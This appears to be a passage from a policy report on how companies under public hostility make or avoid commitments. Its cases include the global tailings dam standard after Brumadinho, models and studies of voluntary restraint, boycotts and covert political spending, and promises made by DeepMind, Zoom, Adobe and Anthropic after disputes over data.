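The investors could threaten to divest as well as make requests. The Church of England Pensions Board sold its shares in Vale immediately after the disaster, and the Swedish funds and the German firm Union Investment also excluded the company. Claims Journal (2019) reported in June that investors might review their holdings in companies that failed to answer. Large pension funds have a particular interest in dam safety because they own shares in almost every listed company and lose money whichever company's dam fails.

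### Who won what in the drafting

Bruno Oberle, a former head of Switzerland's environment agency, chaired the project, called the Global Tailings Review. He chose a panel of seven experts to write the standard, and a larger advisory group commented on it. Some advisers complained that too few of them came from civil society and affected communities, so Oberle invited more. In August 2019 the advisory group rejected the first draft, and the panel rewrote it. The three organisations in charge settled the last major disagreements among themselves after the public consultation had closed.

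The industry got its most valuable concession before drafting began, when the terms of reference ruled out banning any technology. The standard therefore allows upstream dams. Global Tailings Review's *Questions Posed During the Launch of the Global Industry Standard* (2020) defends this by quoting the engineer Norbert Morgenstern, who sees nothing wrong with upstream dams if companies follow about a dozen principles to design, build and run them. But he also notes that Chile has banned them since 1970 and that its other dams have performed well in large earthquakes. His argument holds only if companies follow the principles for as long as the dam stands, and the industry needed a standard because some companies had not been that careful.

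In return, mining companies accepted duties that were new to many of them. Under the Global Tailings Review's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), each company must name an executive who is accountable for its dams, tie part of some managers' pay to dam safety, protect whistleblowers and publish information about every dam each year.

The standard gave communities a complaints procedure, a part in emergency planning and a right to "meaningful" involvement in decisions, but no veto. Where a new dam may affect the rights of indigenous or tribal peoples, the company must "work to obtain and maintain" their consent, which is a weaker requirement than obtaining it. The standard has no equivalent requirement for other neighbours, and it sets no minimum distance between a dam and people's homes.

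The experts were divided about the result. *Credibility Crisis* (Hopkins and Kemp, 2021), written by two of the seven panel members, treats the standard as a step change but concludes that the industry largely got what it wanted. (Deanna Kemp also co-wrote the criticism of the social licence discussed earlier.) Earthworks (2020), an environmental group with a seat among the advisers, had objected to vague words in the draft, such as "consider" and "appropriate", and worried that an industry-led body would write the guidance for auditors. The industry-led ICMM published such guidance in May 2021, as MiningWatch Canada's *Credibility Crisis* records.

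### The standard and the four tests

The standard, published on August 5, 2020, has 77 requirements. It classifies dams by how much harm a failure would do, from "low" to "extreme". ICMM's members promised to meet it by August 2023 for dams in the top two classes, "very high" and "extreme", and by August 2025 for all others.

Outsiders can check some of this. Companies must publish each dam's class and the dates of its independent reviews, but only summaries of the findings. Dams in the top two classes need a standing board of independent reviewers and a full safety review at least every five years, while other dams need a full review every ten. The same contractor can't carry out two full reviews of a dam in a row, which makes it less likely to be lenient in the hope of being hired again. But the company still appoints the reviewers, and a contractor may want work at its other dams. The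 engineer with continuing responsibility for a dam may also be a company employee.

For years, no independent body certified companies against the standard. Its three sponsors founded the Global Tailings Management Institute to do this, and it opened in January 2025. In April 2026, after both of the industry's deadlines had passed, Mining Weekly's *GISTM gaining traction* (2026) reported that the institute would "soon" provide independent assurance.

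The standard contains no penalty for breaking it, and the Global Tailings Review said that deciding on sanctions was outside its mandate. Enforcement has therefore fallen mainly to investors, who can sell their shares or vote against directors. The Church of England Pensions Board said it would vote against the chairs of companies that did not commit to the standard. At that point, 183 companies had yet to confirm that they would commit, according to the Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings*. One was the Saudi Arabian Mining Company, which the Saudi state controls, so other shareholders' votes have little effect there. In January 2024 the Church of England counted 77 companies committed to the standard, which made up about 52% of the listed industry's market value, and named 126 smaller companies that had not confirmed.

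Investor pressure also tends to fade between disasters. Hopkins (2020), in *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster*, warns that shareholders have little effect if they hold a board to account only after a major accident, because any one company rarely has such an accident. Annual shareholder votes are more useful.

Companies would find it hard to withdraw from the standard quietly, because it is a condition of ICMM membership and members have published the status of each dam. But four industry groups have been merging their standards into one, which will let companies choose between the global tailings standard and the Canadian mining association's requirements, according to CIM Magazine's *The next chapter in tailings management* (2025). Critics may suspect that companies will choose whichever suits them. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the merged standard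 the latest industry initiative that fails to hold its members accountable.

The law firm White & Case compared the standard with legislation in key mining countries and found it generally stricter. The firm wasn't a neutral judge, since it advised the project and had a partner in the advisory group, but the standard does go beyond most laws on governance and disclosure. It is less strict than some national laws on upstream dams, the type that failed at Brumadinho. Brazil and Chile have both banned their construction.

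### How many dams comply

In November 2025 ICMM reported that 67% of its members' 836 tailings facilities fully met the standard. According to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two-thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*, the share was over 80% for the two most dangerous classes and between 53% and 65% for the others. The deadline was August 2023 for the most dangerous facilities and August 2025 for the rest.

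These figures could make the dams look more or less safe than they are. A dam can fall short because of unfinished community consultation or paperwork, so the figures don't show that a third of the dams are unsafe. But the companies assessed themselves, and Modern Mining (2026) points out that the sites counted as compliant still need an independent audit. The figures also leave out most of the world's mines. Mining Indaba's *Safer, Smarter, Stronger* puts the number of mining and metals facilities worldwide at more than 15,000.

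Critics think even full compliance would leave companies too much discretion. Shortly before the standard came out, scientists, community groups and campaigners published 16 guidelines calling for, among other measures, community consent, a ban on upstream dams, financial guarantees from outside the company and responsibility shared by the whole board of directors. MiningWatch Canada and Earthworks then found that the standard met one of the guidelines, partly met six and failed to meet nine.

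The standard's treatment of existing dams illustrates the critics' point. A dam's engineer can decide that upgrading it to meet the standard's design rules "is not viable", provided an independent reviewer looks at the decision. The company must then reduce the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, and one of its own executives approves the measures. Specialists interviewed by CIM Magazine said that five years on, engineers still disagreed about how to apply this rule and which types of failure count as "credible".

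The industry replies that dams differ too much for uniform rules. For example, critics often recommend storing tailings dry, but the Global Tailings Review says that heavy rain can soak a dry stack and liquefy its base. Emma Gagen of ICMM told CIM Magazine that the standard "sets a very high bar" and that meeting it takes teams of specialists a long time. Engineers qualified to take responsibility for a dam are also in short supply. Luis Torres-Cruz, a mining engineer at the University of British Columbia, thinks many companies are making an honest effort, but he would like the standard to put more emphasis on slow failures such as polluted groundwater.

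This is a good argument for letting engineers who know the site choose the method, but it doesn't explain why the company should also choose the reviewers. Nobody yet knows how many collapses the standard has prevented. Global Tailings Review's *Co-conveners* quotes an assurance from the expert panel that the standard would have prevented Brumadinho, but the project said in written answers to questions that claims about past failures are "necessarily speculative".

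### What made the commitment possible

At least four things helped produce the standard. The disaster was impossible to ignore, a few large companies dominated the industry, investors could exclude those companies from their portfolios, and engineers could measure much of the hazard. All but the disaster were in place before 2019. ICMM brought the big companies together, and pension funds owned their shares. Adam Matthews of the Church of England Pensions Board told Global Business Reports (*Adam Matthews*, 2021) that tailings dams had worried the fund since the Mariana collapse. In 2017 UNEP published a report calling for a public database of dams and for companies to avoid the riskiest designs. None of this produced a common standard or a public database before Brumadinho. The investors called it "tragic that it takes such a catastrophe to focus minds" in the collection that Oberle and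 colleagues edited.

Earlier disasters had not been enough either. A dam failed at Mount Polley in Canada in 2014 and another near Mariana in 2015, and ICMM responded in 2016 with a position statement. Brumadinho may have had more effect because it killed so many people, because a camera filmed it, or because Vale was involved for the second time. But the earlier work probably helped. The investors could make specific demands within days because they had already been thinking about the problem.

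AI companies' situation is less favourable than the mining industry's in two respects. A dam's height and volume are easy to state and compare, while outside evaluators of AI labs are still working out what to measure. Also, the people angry with Vale wanted safer dams, so the promise most likely to restore trust would also reduce the danger. In disputes over AI companies' data practices, the promise most likely to restore trust is about how they handle data, which is different from a promise that would reduce the danger from their AI systems.

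## Boycotted companies: voluntary programmes and hidden political spending

Most unpopular companies anger people through something they do every day rather than through a disaster like the one at Brumadinho. Those people have to decide whether campaigning for a law is worth the trouble. The company can influence that decision by voluntarily limiting the practice first. It can also fight the law, either openly or in ways the public can't easily follow. Research on pollution and consumer boycotts gives some idea of when companies choose each response.

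### How a company can pre-empt a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat regulation as a contest in which the public must spend time and money to take part, even if it wins. People who want a pollution law must learn about the hazard, find others who agree and settle on a demand before they can start lobbying. A company can therefore offer less than the law would require, and people may still prefer the offer because it spares them a campaign.

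The model has three stages. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none. The public sees the cut and decides whether to organise. If it does, both sides lobby, and their spending determines how much more pollution the law makes companies cut. Finally, the companies make and sell their products, and their costs rise with the total amount of pollution cut.

Let *f* be the fixed cost of organising. Let *U*(*v*) be the public's welfare if companies cut pollution by *v* and nobody organises. Let *W*(*v*) be its welfare if it organises after the same cut, counting what it spends on lobbying but not *f*. The public stays out of politics if

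*U*(*v*) ≥ *W*(*v*) − *f*.

The companies look for the smallest cut that satisfies this condition. They make it only if it is more profitable than cutting nothing and fighting over the law.

If *f* is very high, nobody will organise whatever the companies do, so the companies offer nothing. As *f* falls, the pollution cut needed to keep the public out of politics grows. Below some level of *f*, that cut may cost the companies more than a political fight, and voluntary restraint then drops sharply to zero. Whether this drop occurs depends on how quickly costs and benefits change as pollution falls, and Maxwell and colleagues report that numerical examples of either result are easy to construct.

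Cutting pollution voluntarily can leave a company worse off, because people can accept the cut and then campaign for more. In the model, a company that makes a voluntary cut and still faces a campaign usually ends up cutting more in total than if it had waited for the law. An offer slightly too small to prevent a campaign is therefore usually worse for the company than no offer.

Two other features of the model matter for safety promises. First, the restraint has to be binding, for instance because the company has built it into a factory. If the company could reverse a pollution cut once people stopped pressing for a law, the cut would not affect their decision. Second, companies can free-ride. Each would prefer that its competitors make the cuts that prevent a law, so industries will pre-empt fewer laws if their members can't coordinate. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities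 should let companies agree on pollution limits.

### How growing hostility could end voluntary restraint

An extension of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates how rising hostility could affect one company. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and cost the company 12. Each unit of voluntary restraint is worth 1 to the public and costs the company 1. The company could also lobby for a weak law, at a total cost of 8, including compliance.

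Hostility lowers the cost of organising, because angry people are easier to recruit and existing groups already have their names. The public will accept voluntary restraint by companies only if it is worth at least as much as a law minus the cost of organising to get that law passed. If that cost falls from 6 to 3 and then to 1, the restraint must be worth more each time.

| Cost of organising | Restraint needed to prevent a campaign | Company's cheapest response |
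| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Restraint, costing 4 |
| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Restraint, costing 7 |
| 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Lobbying for a weak law, costing 8 |

Hostility can therefore strengthen a company's commitments at first, but later lead it to lobby instead. The public may end up worse off. If the weak law is worth 5 to the public and organising costs 1, the public gains 4, compared with the 7 it was getting from voluntary restraint. Maxwell and colleagues similarly warn that government funding for consumer advocates could make organising so cheap that companies stop restraining themselves.

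The switch in the last row depends on the public expecting to get the full law. If people foresaw a law worth only 5, they would settle for 4 units of restraint, which the company would be willing to provide. The example therefore fits a public that is too optimistic about politics, or one that has nobody to make a deal for it. In the original model, people foresee the outcome correctly, and the switch can still happen, but only under some assumptions about costs and benefits.

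The example also leaves out the possibility that hostility makes people want a stricter law. They would then demand more restraint, and the switch would come earlier. A company may also do both, offering some restraint while it lobbies to weaken whatever law follows.

### The test on toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. From 1987 Congress required factories to report their releases of several hundred chemicals, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. Publication made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. Releases of 17 of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them.

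The researchers then compared US states over those six years. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of members that two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had per 1,000 residents. They compared this with the amount of the 17 chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that released most of them. One more member per 1,000 residents was associated with a reduction in this rate equal to about 5% of its average. That is a large increase in membership, since states averaged 2.2 members per 1,000 residents.

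Places with cleaner industry might attract environmentalists, in which case low pollution would explain the membership. To address this, Maxwell and colleagues used the membership predicted from facts such as a state's education level and its vote in the 1988 presidential election. This works only if those facts affect pollution through membership alone. A well-educated state could also have newer factories, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

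Companies may also have been responding to investors. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out, and that those whose shares fell furthest later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Investors could have feared new laws, but they could also have feared lawsuits or lost customers.

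In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme that asked companies to reduce their releases of the same 17 chemicals, with no penalty for refusing. Over the next three years, releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, and releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues think companies may have taken the programme as a sign that regulation was coming.

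Montana was the only state where the release rate did not fall. A single copper company had dominated its politics for much of the twentieth century, and the researchers suggest that organising there was still too difficult to worry companies. The rate did fall in California, although the researchers thought companies in states with very strong environmental groups might give up on restraint because regulation was inevitable. The study therefore supports the prediction that a growing threat of regulation brings more restraint, but it offers no clear example of the switch to lobbying.

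### Whether modest programmes satisfy people

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for a law. They described such programmes to voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules.

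Surprisingly, the programmes worked on activists and officials. Voters may know little about an industry, but people who work on policy could be expected to notice when a company offers less than a law would require.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An earlier version by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part. A programme that leaves out a large polluter may fail to prevent a law, which would then bind the companies that did join. This gives members a reason to pressure the holdout, but also gives the holdout a strong bargaining position. Frontier AI labs are few enough that they could all join a programme fairly easily, but one lab's refusal could make it fail.

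The experiments also suggest a mechanism other than the cost of organising, because people can tell a researcher they want a strict law without having to campaign for it. They may have wanted the law less because the programme had already dealt with the worst of the problem. Maxwell and colleagues' model allows for this, since each further cut in pollution is worth less to the public than the one before. But people may also have overestimated what the programme would achieve.

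These explanations have different implications for the public. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, pre-empting a law with a voluntary programme leaves both companies and the public better off than if companies had done nothing and the public had fought for the law. People can always organise if the programme offers too little, so when they don't, they show that they prefer it. This argument assumes that people know what the programme offers. If they think a modest programme is a strong one, they may give up a law that would have been worth fighting for. Malhotra and colleagues describe voluntary programmes as an understudied source of corporate power.

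The public is especially likely to overestimate promises about AI safety tests, because it can't see the hazards the tests are meant to catch. But people who distrust a company may discount whatever it offers. The experiments measured immediate reactions to a description, whereas in a real dispute campaigners would have months to argue that the programme was weak.

### What happens to a boycotted company's political money

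Boycotts offer a way to study companies facing open hostility. In Egorov and Harstad's model (*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, 2015), a boycott makes self-regulation more likely if there is no public regulator, but makes public regulation more likely if there is one. The published version adds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, McDonnell and Werner (2015) studied how boycotted companies change their political giving, a response that neither Maxwell's model nor this one covers in detail. They searched the six largest US newspapers for boycotts between 1990 and 2007 and found 213. This gave them 203 cases of a boycotted company with enough financial data to study. They matched each to a company in the same industry that was similar in size and reputation but was not being boycotted.

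McDonnell and Werner looked at donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs). A company's PAC collects money from its managers, some other employees and its shareholders, and gives it to candidates in the company's name. Anyone can look up the recipients. The researchers compared the quarter before each boycott with the quarter after it, then subtracted the change at the matched companies from the change at the boycotted ones.

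PAC giving fell at the boycotted companies relative to the others, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The paper's text gives the fall as about 1.6%, while its regression results, read in the usual way, imply nearly 40%, with a margin of error from about 2% to over 60%. These PACs gave only about $24,000 a quarter on average before the boycott, so even a 40% fall would be little money for a large company.

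Politicians also refunded more of the boycotted companies' contributions. Refunds had been about 2% of the total, and after a boycott this share rose by 1.6 percentage points relative to the matched companies, which McDonnell and Werner describe as roughly a doubling. They argue that politicians fear guilt by association. Most politicians are very reluctant to give money back, so even a small rise in refunds suggests that some thought a link with the company had become a liability.

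McDonnell and Werner later found that, beyond the damage to donations, boycotted companies received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts. Losing contracts is probably the most expensive of these effects, and a company could reasonably make promises to avoid it.

But the 2015 study gives no sign that conceding helped. About 23% of the companies publicly agreed to the boycotters' demands. The share of refunds rose by 2.4 points at these companies and by 0.8 points at the others, though neither rise is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. McDonnell and Werner suggest that a concession may confirm the accusation. The share rose by 1.2 points at companies that issued at least one press release about their good works in the six months after the boycott, and by 2.1 points at those that issued none.

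The differences between these groups are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and the study covered only the quarter after the boycott, when some concessions may not have happened yet. The results therefore don't show that press releases work better than concessions. But they offer little encouragement to a company deciding whether to make an expensive promise. The commitment hypothesis assumes that a real concession restores some acceptance, and the study found no sign of this among politicians.

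### Less visible ways to influence politics

Companies that give less through their PACs may still be spending on politics in other ways. McDonnell and Werner (2017), in *Into the Dark*, again used data on boycotts and found that as PAC giving fell, the chief executives' personal donations and the companies' lobbying spending rose. McDonnell and Werner interpret this as a move toward more covert activity, which activists and shareholders find harder to monitor.

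A chief executive's donation appears under a personal name, so voters can connect it to the company only if they know who runs it. US lobbying disclosures don't name the individual officials a company tried to influence. A company could easily publish those names, so the shift to lobbying may involve secrecy as well as capture.

Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021) studied reputation more generally in *Corporate Political Power*. They found that companies moved toward less traceable political activity as their reputations fell. In a second study, they found that election campaigns were more likely to obscure a chief executive's employer in donation records if the company had a poor reputation. One campaign recorded Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as an "Investor". Another gave no employer for Steve Ballmer, who was then running Microsoft.

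Politicians seem to help hide their ties to unpopular companies. Within a month of the 2010 explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig, Congressman Charles Gonzalez returned a contribution from the company. He said it made sense for everyone if a company's PAC stopped giving while the company was under scrutiny. An unpopular company may therefore have trouble finding politicians who will accept open contributions.

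Scholars disagree about whether this reduces the company's influence. The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan have compared political money to water, which finds a way around any obstacle. Shanor and colleagues reply that traceable money can go unspent because no politician wants to be seen accepting it. They therefore favour stricter disclosure, with companies naming the officials they lobby and reporting their gifts to political non-profits. But the rise in lobbying after boycotts fits the water comparison quite well. Traceability seems to limit one form of spending, but to limit the total it would have to cover the alternatives too.

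Companies may also avoid visible politics before anyone boycotts them. In *Do Companies Try to Avoid Public Backlash?*, Sumner (2022) found that companies that reported worries about social media and damage to their reputation in their annual reports were less likely than others to give through a PAC bearing their name or to lobby the federal government directly. Sumner's interviews provided strong evidence that companies deliberately hide their political advocacy, and weaker evidence that they try to make it more acceptable to the public.

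Sumner's result on lobbying seems to conflict with McDonnell and Werner's, possibly because the studies cover different companies. Most companies don't lobby the federal government, and one that sells to consumers may prefer to leave politics to a trade association. A company already in a public fight has less to lose from being seen to lobby, and may need to lobby more. If this is right, some companies stay out of visible politics because they fear hostility, and others become more involved once they face it.

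Jia, Markus and Werner's *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* offers a theory of when companies hide political activity. It distinguishes organisational concealment, such as having a think tank lobby for the company, from informational concealment, in which the company manipulates public information to hide its lobbying. According to McCombs' *What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, their model predicts that companies hide more in three cases: when hiding is cheap and the penalty for being caught is low, when they would get most of the benefit or bear most of the cost of a policy, and when a politician's support is hard to win.

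In this model, public hostility could push a company towards or away from hiding its political spending. It makes politicians harder to win over in public, which favours concealment, but it also draws more scrutiny from journalists and campaigners and makes getting caught more damaging. The model's prediction about who benefits may help to show which is more likely. A company fighting a rule that mainly affects itself has a strong reason to act alone and in secret. If a rule affects the whole industry, competitors share the benefit of defeating it, so companies are more likely to work openly through a trade association or, as some AI companies have done, a political committee.

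### Whether boycotts cause the change

The trouble that prompts a boycott may be enough by itself to change a company's political behaviour. BP faced boycotts because of an oil spill, and politicians would have had good reason to return its donations even without a boycott. A company in such trouble also faces investigations and proposed laws, which give it reason to hire more lobbyists.

McDonnell and Werner's 2015 study rules out some versions of this objection. The boycotted companies and the companies matched to them had similar trends in refunds over the year before the boycott, so the targets were not already slowly losing favour with politicians. A gap opened in the quarter of the boycott, then narrowed but did not close within the year. Before the boycott, the two groups were also similar in profitability, political leaning and PAC giving, although the boycotted companies had somewhat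 more employees.

Matching can't rule out that a sudden scandal set off both the boycott and the refunds, because a scandal would also produce similar trends before the boycott and an immediate gap after it. Refunds rose by 3.4 points for boycotts that received more than one newspaper article and by 1.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for those that received only one. This difference doesn't settle the question, because heavier coverage could mean that more people heard about the boycott or that the company had done something worse.

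Of this evidence, refunds probably depend most on public hostility, because politicians usually return money for the sake of appearances. The rise in lobbying is easier to explain by the company's other problems. A better test would compare boycotted companies with companies that had similar scandals but no boycott. Another would use boycotts over long-standing practices, where no new event could explain the timing.

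Sumner's comparison faces a simpler version of the same objection. Companies that warn investors about their reputation may be mostly consumer brands with little business before the federal government. Such companies would lobby less even if they didn't fear the public. Her interviews are more useful here because she could ask companies about their reasons.

Much of the anger over AI companies' data practices concerns copying that happened long ago. If boycotts themselves change how companies behave, organised anger over data could push AI companies toward less visible political activity without any new scandal. If scandals cause most of the change, a bigger shift is likely to follow a specific event, such as a court ruling or a leak of users' conversations.

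## Patient records and customer content: promises made after data disputes

Enough time has passed to see what became of some promises AI companies made during data disputes. The oldest case involves DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, and the medical records of about 1.6 million hospital patients. Later disputes were about terms of service, the contracts people accept, usually without reading them, when they sign up for software.

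### How DeepMind got the records

In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), approached DeepMind about building software with patient data. This led to Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses on their phones when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. Streams used a formula the NHS had already published and involved no AI.

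Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed how the deal unfolded. DeepMind began receiving records on November 18, 2015. It announced the project the following February without mentioning that it held millions of identifiable records. The public learned this on April 29, 2016, from an investigation by the magazine *New Scientist*. The data included every blood test from the previous five years, and hospital stays for problems unrelated to kidneys, such as broken bones.

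British rules let a hospital share records without explicit consent with those directly caring for the patient. DeepMind and the Royal Free claimed that this covered everyone in the data, although the Royal Free said that a little over one in six inpatients had acute kidney injury. An app has to check many people without the condition to find those who have it, so some of the other inpatients' records were relevant too. The direct-care argument is much harder to make for people who had never had the blood test, had left the hospital years before or had died, and the data included all of these groups.

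The eight-page contract also allowed far more than a kidney app. It covered tools for diagnosis and treatment "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", with no limit on the use of AI. DeepMind assured the public that it would never link the records to Google accounts, products or services. Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt DeepMind's sincerity, but found little or no legal basis for the assurance in its agreements with the hospital.

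On July 3, 2017, the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free hospital had broken it. WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017) reprints the ruling, which criticised the hospital for not telling patients enough about how their data were used. The Commissioner could have fined the hospital up to £500,000, or about 31 pence per patient, but imposed no fine. According to SecurityWeek, the hospital had to establish a legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. The Commissioner required nothing of DeepMind, because the law made the hospital responsible as the "data controller", the body that decides how data are used.

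### What DeepMind promised

DeepMind responded on the day of the ruling. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted the company had underestimated both the rules on patient data and people's fears about a technology company working in health. They also said it was a mistake not to publicise the work in 2015. By the time of the ruling, DeepMind had replaced the first contract with a much more detailed one and had begun publishing its contracts with hospitals.

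They also pointed to a panel of nine independent reviewers. DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, two months before the *New Scientist* story, so it was not responding to an outcry, though it may have expected trouble because it was asking for medical records as part of Google. The detailed contract, the publication of contracts and the work with patients better fit the hypothesis that hostility produces credible commitments, because they came after the exposure.

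The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusual freedom. According to its first report (2017), it had £50,000 a year to spend on any experts it chose, without DeepMind's approval. Members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak freely to the press. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in the report that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading to go without secrecy agreements.

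The reviewers used this freedom to commission a legal opinion and a security review, which found some minor weaknesses that DeepMind then dealt with. They also told the company to adopt a firm policy of publishing all future contracts with public bodies, with few or no redactions. DeepMind gave a softer reply, saying it continued to suggest publication to its partners.

The arrangement gave the reviewers better incentives than Vale's dam auditors had. The reviewers were unpaid at first, and the fee they proposed in 2018 was £6,157 a year, so none of them stood to lose much by offending DeepMind. The weak point was appointments, because the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) agreed that a DeepMind executive would make the final decision on new members nominated by its chair and a DeepMind representative.

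There is little sign that the panel won over people who distrusted DeepMind. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) reports that the reviewers found no sign that DeepMind shared patient data with Google, but expected public suspicion to be difficult to overcome. The privacy campaigners medConfidential thought the panel had been lenient with the company. They objected in particular to the panel's call for a way to test software without compromising confidential records, when such methods already existed and DeepMind had not used them. But medConfidential were committed critics, and a less involved patient might have found the panel more persuasive.

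### A log that nobody could alter

The most ambitious promise came in March 2017, while the Commissioner was still investigating. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) described a plan to record every use of patient data, and the reason for it, in a log that hospitals could search in real time. The plan would have replaced trust in people with mathematical verification.

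The log would pass each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It would combine these codes in pairs, then pair the results, and so on until a single code summarised the whole log, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. A hospital that had kept yesterday's summary code could then detect any later change to yesterday's entries. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 codes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million.

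This protects what is in the log, but the log would not show a use of data that was never recorded there. Suleyman and Laurie acknowledged that the company would also need experts to audit its code and data centres, to show that no other software was accessing the records.

DeepMind hoped to have the first parts of the technology working in 2017, but it told its reviewers in June 2018 that development was still under way. The plan was a statement of intent with no penalty for delay, so it did not meet the standard for a credible commitment.

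### What happened when the team moved to Google

In their 2018 report, the reviewers identified the main weakness of all these promises before it mattered. They asked what would stop Alphabet, which owned both Google and DeepMind, from ordering DeepMind's health team to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. The law would still apply, but the reviewers cared mostly about the steps that went beyond it. They urged DeepMind to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

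The panel also found the promise about Google unclear. DeepMind had promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a research project on breast scans was going to use Google's cloud storage. A patient might see this as a broken promise, even if a hospital saw it as ordinary, secure storage. The panel asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant.

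*DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) praised the review panel as an innovative form of oversight whose challenges made the company better. Five months later, on November 13, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a way to reach more patients. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a structure for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. The panel had published two annual reports. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

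Whether DeepMind broke its promise about Google depends on how one reads it. Read literally, it was a promise not to link patients' records to Google accounts or services, and there is no public evidence that Google did this. Healthcare Innovation reported DeepMind's position that nothing was changing, while privacy advocates circulated the old assurance online. But DeepMind had also said it "operates autonomously from Google", according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. Anyone who had relied on that would have felt misled when the whole team became part of Google.

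The hospitals' contracts lasted better than the panel. Google needed each hospital to agree to a new contract, and DeepMind (2019) said it had given them time to ask questions and decide whether to continue. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) lists five that signed. The sixth, in Yeovil, declined, saying it did not need Streams at the time. At least on paper, the hospitals kept control over patient data because they were parties to a contract. The reviewers had only a pledge, so the company could end their work without their consent, and patients had no formal say.

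The Commissioner's demands on the Royal Free also lasted. Royal Free London reports that in July 2019 the Commissioner had no outstanding concerns about Streams and accepted that the hospital had done everything required. MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reports that Google later shut Streams down in favour of another product for doctors.

Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. A representative claim like this has to work for every member of the group, including those whose records revealed almost nothing. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024 because not every member had a realistic chance of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or more than a trivial loss of it. Individual patients could still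 have stronger claims, but few people will pay for a lawsuit over one hospital record. A company that mishandles the data of a million people may therefore face less legal risk than one would expect from the number affected.

### Zoom and Adobe rewrite their terms

In August 2023, users of the video-calling service Zoom noticed a clause that seemed to let the company train AI on their meetings. The clause, which Zoom had changed that March, gave the company a broad licence over customers' content and listed machine learning and AI among the permitted uses. Doctors, lawyers and therapists hold confidential conversations on Zoom, so the complaints spread quickly.

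On August 7, about a day later, Zoom added a sentence promising not to train its AI on audio, video or chat content without the customer's consent. But the customer is often an employer or meeting host, and a guest who disliked the host's choice could only leave the meeting. On August 11 Zoom removed the exception for consent. The new terms ruled out using customers' audio, video, chats, shared screens or attachments to train its own or other companies' models.

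Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had a similar dispute in June 2024. A pop-up asked users to accept terms that let Adobe access their content automatically and manually, and analyse it with machine learning. Artists feared that Adobe would train image generators on their unpublished work, and some had promised their clients confidentiality. Adobe replied that it had never trained its generative AI on customers' content, and that it needed access for purposes such as finding child abuse images. Within two weeks it had published new terms that ruled out such training, except on work that people submit to its stock-image marketplace. The new terms don't rule out using customers' content for other kinds of machine learning.

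Zoom and Adobe moved far faster than any mine or pulp mill, partly because they had little to give up. By their own accounts, neither was doing what users feared, so each gave up a possible future use of data and lost no existing product. Even a widely distrusted company has reason to make a promise when it gives up almost nothing by doing so. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond if people demanded a major sacrifice.

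### Anthropic and Meta train on users' words

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had generally not trained on consumers' chats, except those that users sent as feedback or that its systems flagged for safety review. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats unless users opted out. It gave existing users until September 28 to choose, then extended the deadline to October 8. Anthropic would keep users' data for up to five years if they allowed training and for 30 days if they refused.

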